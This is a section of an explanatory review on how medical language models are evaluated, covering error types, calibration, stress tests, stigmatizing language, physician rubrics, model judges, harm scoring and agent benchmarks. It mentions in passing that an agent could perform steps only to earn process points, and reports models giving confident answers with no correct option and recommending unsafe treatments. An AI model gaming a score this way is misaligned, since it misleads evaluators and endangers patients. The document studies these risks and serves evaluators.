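If 300 notes contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would affect 100 patients a year in a hospital that writes 10,000 discharge summaries annually. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free notes.

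### What kinds of errors do models make?

Evaluators have to sort errors before they can weight them. In *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of ten of the top models on MedBench, a Chinese suite that covers medical knowledge, language, reasoning and safety. Three experts agreed on eight categories of error.

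| Category | Meaning | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The answer lacks a required point | 39.7% |
| Faulty causal reasoning | The answer infers too much or too little | 17.1% |
| Hallucination | The answer contains something with no basis in the question or in medical knowledge | 16.1% |
| Format mismatch | The answer breaks the required format | 11.0% |
| Inconsistency, no answer, completely wrong output, or unprofessional wording | Four separate categories | 16.2% together |

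The number of responses is 42,766 in the abstract and 44,711 in the results section, but the share of each error type is calculated from the 11,909 errors. These shares varied a lot by task. Hallucinations made up 64% of errors when models had to write medical text, and omissions made up 96.3% of errors in complex reasoning.

The abstract calls that last figure a "staggering" omission rate, but it means that 858 of 891 errors were omissions, not that the models left something out of 96% of their answers. The paper also gives 891 as the number of responses in that category, so it is unclear how many correct answers, if any, the count includes.

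The omission formula gives every required point the same weight, so sorting errors by kind does not show which are most dangerous. One MedBench question asks for the signs of intestinal tuberculosis, and its reference answer has seven points, including anaemia. Another asks how to treat a 65-year-old man with low blood pressure who has just lost about 600 ml of blood, and its reference answer has four points, including stopping the bleeding. An answer that omits anaemia loses a seventh of the points, while one that omits stopping the bleeding loses a quarter, which is more only because the second list is shorter.

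The answers date from June to December 2024, so the shares may differ for current models. Jiang and colleagues also warn that some categories overlap, since a false causal claim can count as either bad reasoning or a hallucination. The large share of omissions is still a useful warning, because a doctor who reads a summary can often spot an invented diagnosis but has to go back to the record to spot a missing one.

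### Confidence and declining to answer

A hospital could live with more errors if the model flagged the answers most likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

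$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. Its ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.05, or 0.125.

A model's confidence helps a doctor choose which answers to check only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A low ECE does not guarantee this. A model that is right 62.5% of the time and always reports 62.5% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same on every answer.

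In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave 12 models 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five specialties and asked how confident each model was in its answers. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time but averaged 76% confidence, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and averaged 63%. For every model, average confidence was at most 5.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A hospital that checked only the low-confidence answers would have caught few of the errors. The models are now old, and exam questions differ from hospital notes, so the study mainly shows why confidence should be tested separately from accuracy.

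Abstention means declining to answer, and most benchmarks discourage it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if:

$$p - c(1-p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A model should always guess if a wrong answer loses no points, but if a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. BRIDGE's classification tasks deduct nothing for a wrong answer and replace a refusal with a random label, so declining is no better than guessing.

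Models also too rarely decline to answer when no option is correct. Griot and colleagues, in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025), included exam questions with no correct option, and models still gave confident answers. How often a model abstains can also depend on the language, as Phi-4-mini's results in Swahili and Somali showed.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to be overoptimistic in their inferences and suggest BRIDGE as a foundation for studying the problem. But its output templates have no field for the model's confidence. For open models, the team could record the probability the model assigned to its chosen label, which would give a rough measure of confidence without changing the prompt. They could also restore answer options such as the "unknown" label in the gout task.

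### Stress tests

A stress test changes the input and checks whether the answer changes only when it should. The woman's list of problems should stay the same if "SOB" in her note is replaced with "short of breath", but it should change if "Denies CP" (chest pain) is replaced with "CP". A model can do well on the original note and fail both tests.

The simplest version changes the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. MedBench presents each question five times, with the right answer in a different position each time. On the safety and ethics questions, average accuracy was 0.80 and consistency was 0.79, compared with a consistency of 0.94 on the medical knowledge questions. MedBench describes the safety and ethics questions as those where mistakes matter most, and the models therefore failed the consistency test on about a fifth of them.

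Researchers can also remove information that the answer depends on. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from image-based medical questions, and leading models often still chose the right option. Some questions contained enough text to work out the answer, but the result also suggests that models used clues unrelated to the image. Similarly, a classifier could label many MedNLI items without the patient's history.

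A more aggressive method uses other AI systems to search for changes that make the model fail. MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, describes one such "living" audit, published in *Nature Health*. Even without pressure, top models sometimes invented medical facts and citations or recommended unsafe treatments. In the 2025 preprint *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues tested 15 models whose median accuracy on MedQA was above 80%. Under the changing tests, the models failed 94% of the questions they had previously answered correctly.

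That 94% shows that the models have a weakness, but not how often they would fail in a clinic. The attacking program keeps trying until something works, whereas patients and doctors don't choose their words to make a model fail. A hospital would need to test the models on ordinary notes to find out how often the weakness matters.

Stress tests built from plausible cases can find dangerous errors that benchmark scores miss. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* summarizes a study of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The tool did best on cases of moderate urgency and worst on the least and most urgent ones. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including cases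 of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within days. An average over all levels of urgency would have made the tool look much safer.

The 960 responses are not independent cases, so the 52% is based on a fairly small number of emergencies. The figure is also dated, because in June 2026 OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care. Running the same 960 prompts on the newer model would measure the improvement.

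Higher average scores may not eliminate the most dangerous errors. Yesil (2026) reports in *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* that leading models in a recent test handled children's symptoms correctly almost every time but still gave dangerous advice on certain clusters of questions. Even low error rates matter in widely used consumer tools. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in 10,000 of them got dangerous advice, that would be 23,000 people a week.

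### Stigmatizing language

A reply can also do harm when its final label is correct. Suppose the woman stopped lisinopril because it made her cough, but a model outputs reasoning that she "failed" her treatment because she is "non-compliant", followed by "Diagnosis: Heart Failure". BRIDGE's script scores only the diagnosis, so the reply gets full marks. If the hospital stores the reasoning, the next doctor will read that she is a difficult patient.

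BRIDGE's chain-of-thought runs produced about 13 million replies, which makes them unusually good material for studying stigmatizing language in models' reasoning. In a talk for the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the BRIDGE team announced the first large-scale analysis of such language. The announcement gives no rates, so it does not show which models or tasks are worst.

Other studies do measure how common such language is. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* reports that more than 35% of answers about alcohol and drug problems contained it. The share fell to about 6% when the prompts included instructions to avoid it, though a hospital would have to know to add them. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues found that, across 36,000 clinical vignettes, o3-mini and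 DeepSeek-R1 often repeated racial and gender stereotypes about who gets which disease.

Stigmatizing language in a note can also shift a model's clinical decisions. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) showed this with pairs of invented cases that had the same clinical facts. One version was neutral, and the other used wording that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms, blamed the patient for the illness or invoked a derogatory stereotype. For the woman in the note, the test would compare "reports being short of breath" with "claims to be short of breath" and check whether the model still recommended an ultrasound of her heart.

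Automatic counts of stigmatizing words can mislead. A model that writes "drug abuser" may only be copying a doctor's note, and a sentence can blame a patient without using any listed word. A fair measure would compare the model's text with the note it read and include a human check of a sample of the flagged passages. Paired cases avoid much of this problem because they measure whether the model's decisions change, but researchers write the pairs themselves, and real notes may be less blunt.

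### Rubrics written by physicians

Several newer benchmarks replace the single reference answer with a list of things a good reply should and shouldn't contain. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025. Its 5,000 conversations come with 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

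Here is an invented rubric for the woman's question about restarting lisinopril:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to ask her doctor before restarting it | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions that similar drugs rarely cause the cough | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tells her to stop taking apixaban | −10 | No | Yes | No |
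| Score | | 10/15 = 67% | 5/15 = 33% | 5/15 = 33% |

A rubric score can account for how severe an error is, which ROUGE cannot do. Reply B resembles a good answer more than Reply A does, but it loses 10 of the 15 points it earned because of its dangerous advice. Yet it still ties with Reply C, which only lacks detail and would be much better for a patient. Benchmark builders could avoid such ties by separately reporting how often models trigger the most negative criteria.

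HealthBench uses a model, GPT-4.1, to grade replies because physicians can't check thousands of them against thousands of criteria. On criteria that several physicians had agreed on, GPT-4.1 matched physicians' judgments with a macro F1 of about 0.71, roughly how well individual physicians matched each other. HealthBench also reports the worst score among several replies to the same conversation, which is useful because a patient normally sees only one reply.

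In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 led HealthBench with 60%, and GPT-4o scored 32%. A successor, HealthBench Professional, covers the questions clinicians ask. iatroX's *HealthBench Professional and the New Race to Benchmark Clinical AI Properly* reports OpenAI's result of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, higher than the score of physicians with unlimited time and web access. The two benchmarks use different conversations and criteria, so the similar top scores do not show that progress stopped.

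Outscoring physicians on a rubric is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a long reply can meet more criteria than the short one a busy doctor would write, and the rubric may not penalize the extra length. OpenAI also built the benchmark, the grader and the winning product. These problems don't make the result wrong, but a hospital should want an independent test.

Public rubrics also have a contamination problem. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared general models with two specialized clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on several benchmarks, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* recounts OpenEvidence's reply that the models had probably seen the questions before. OpenEvidence has an obvious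 interest in that conclusion, but testing the models on new, unpublished questions would show whether it is right.

### Panels of model judges

MedHELM, introduced in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), sorts medical tasks into five clinician-checked categories, such as decision support and writing notes. Three language models rate each free-text answer, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks.

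The 2025 preprint used the intraclass correlation to compare the panel's ratings with those of clinicians. This measure is 1 if raters agree perfectly and around 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Compared with clinicians' ratings | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Panel of models | 0.47 |
| Other clinicians, on average | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 |

The panel of three models agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other, but BERTScore, which needs no judge, was only 0.03 behind the panel. The low agreement among clinicians may be the more important finding, because it makes a single clinician's rating an unreliable standard for any metric. If the three models were trained on similar text, they may also all overlook the same missing drug, and averaging their ratings won't correct the error.

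MedHELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins across the benchmarks. Unlike BRIDGE, it doesn't average ROUGE with accuracy, but a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 30 points. In the 2025 version, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest win rate, at 66%.

### Counting harm directly

*First, Do NOHARM* (2025) goes furthest in scoring danger instead of similarity to a reference answer. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The benchmark lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response, and three expert judgments per action, 12,747 in all, rate how much it could help or harm the patient. A model's advice is scored on the harm it could do through what it recommends and what it leaves out.

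The worst of 31 models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 22.2% of cases. About 77% of the errors were omissions. Omissions were also the largest category in the MedBench analysis, although the two studies counted errors differently. The best models did about 10 percentage points better on safety than generalist physicians.

NOHARM also suggests that ordinary benchmarks capture safety only in part. Models' safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with their scores on existing tests of AI ability and medical knowledge. Squared, that means the existing tests account for roughly 40% of the variation in safety between models. Models with better exam scores tend to be safer, but a hospital that chose by exam score alone would sometimes pick a less safe model.

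The test's 100 cases are too few to find rare errors, by the 3/*n* rule above. The experts judged possible harm without following patients to see what happened. Because omissions lower the score so much, a model might do well by recommending many tests and referrals, unless the scoring penalizes unnecessary actions strictly enough.

### Agents: scoring the steps

AI agents pose a further problem because they take actions, such as searching a record or ordering a test, before they reach an answer. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark should score these actions as well as the answer. They propose three dimensions, which the table applies to an agent assessing the woman with suspected heart failure.

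| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action appropriateness | Whether the agent takes sensible steps at the right time | It orders the heart ultrasound but never asks about chest pain |
| Process safety | Whether it avoids unsafe steps | It prescribes a drug without checking her kidney function |
| Resource stewardship | Whether it avoids unnecessary tests and costs | It orders a full-body scan |

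An agent could fail in all three ways and still write "Diagnosis: Heart Failure", which BRIDGE would mark as correct. Such shortcuts are one reason Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues consider a final-answer score inadequate. They also point to early evaluations in which giving models tools brought only modest gains and used far more resources.

Doctors often disagree about the best order of steps, so scoring against a single reference path would be as unfair as scoring against a single reference reply. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want expert panels to define an acceptable range, using guidelines and hospital practice. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* similarly argues that an answer that differs from the reference is not automatically an error if the reasoning is safe and based on evidence. Both are proposals rather than experiments, and neither shows that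 process scores would predict patients' outcomes. An agent could also learn to perform steps just to earn points, such as checking allergies without using the result.

Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes MedAgentBench, which gives agents 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated health record system. The best model in the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70%. That model dates from 2024, so the score is a poor guide to current agents. Newer agent tests can be much harder. A Chinese news report, Sina's *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场* (2026), describes a Microsoft Research test from June 2026 on which the strongest model got about 40% right.

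### What TRIPOD-LLM asks authors to disclose

All these tests are easier to judge when their builders explain exactly what they did. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline that Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for studies of language models in health care. The table lists some of its items and why each matters for a clinical benchmark.

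| What authors should disclose | What a reader could then judge |
|---|---|
| The model's version and the date its training data ends | Whether the model could have trained on the test |
| The prompts and how the authors developed them | Whether the model had the annotators' rules |
| Settings such as temperature, which controls randomness | Whether another run would give the same answers |
| How the authors processed the model's output | What happened to refusals and unreadable replies |
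| The annotators' background, instructions and agreement | How far to trust the labels |
| Whether the data and code are available | Whether anyone else can check the result |

Wu and colleagues recommend TRIPOD-LLM for future medical work, and BRIDGE already meets much of it. BRIDGE mainly omits how well the original annotators agreed and some details of the scoring, such as which ROUGE value goes into the average.

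Following the guideline would not make a model safer, and a study that disclosed every item could still count a missing anticoagulant the same as a missing vitamin. Releasing the models' answers, where the datasets' licences allow it, would help more, because other researchers could then weight errors by severity for all 95 models without rerunning them.
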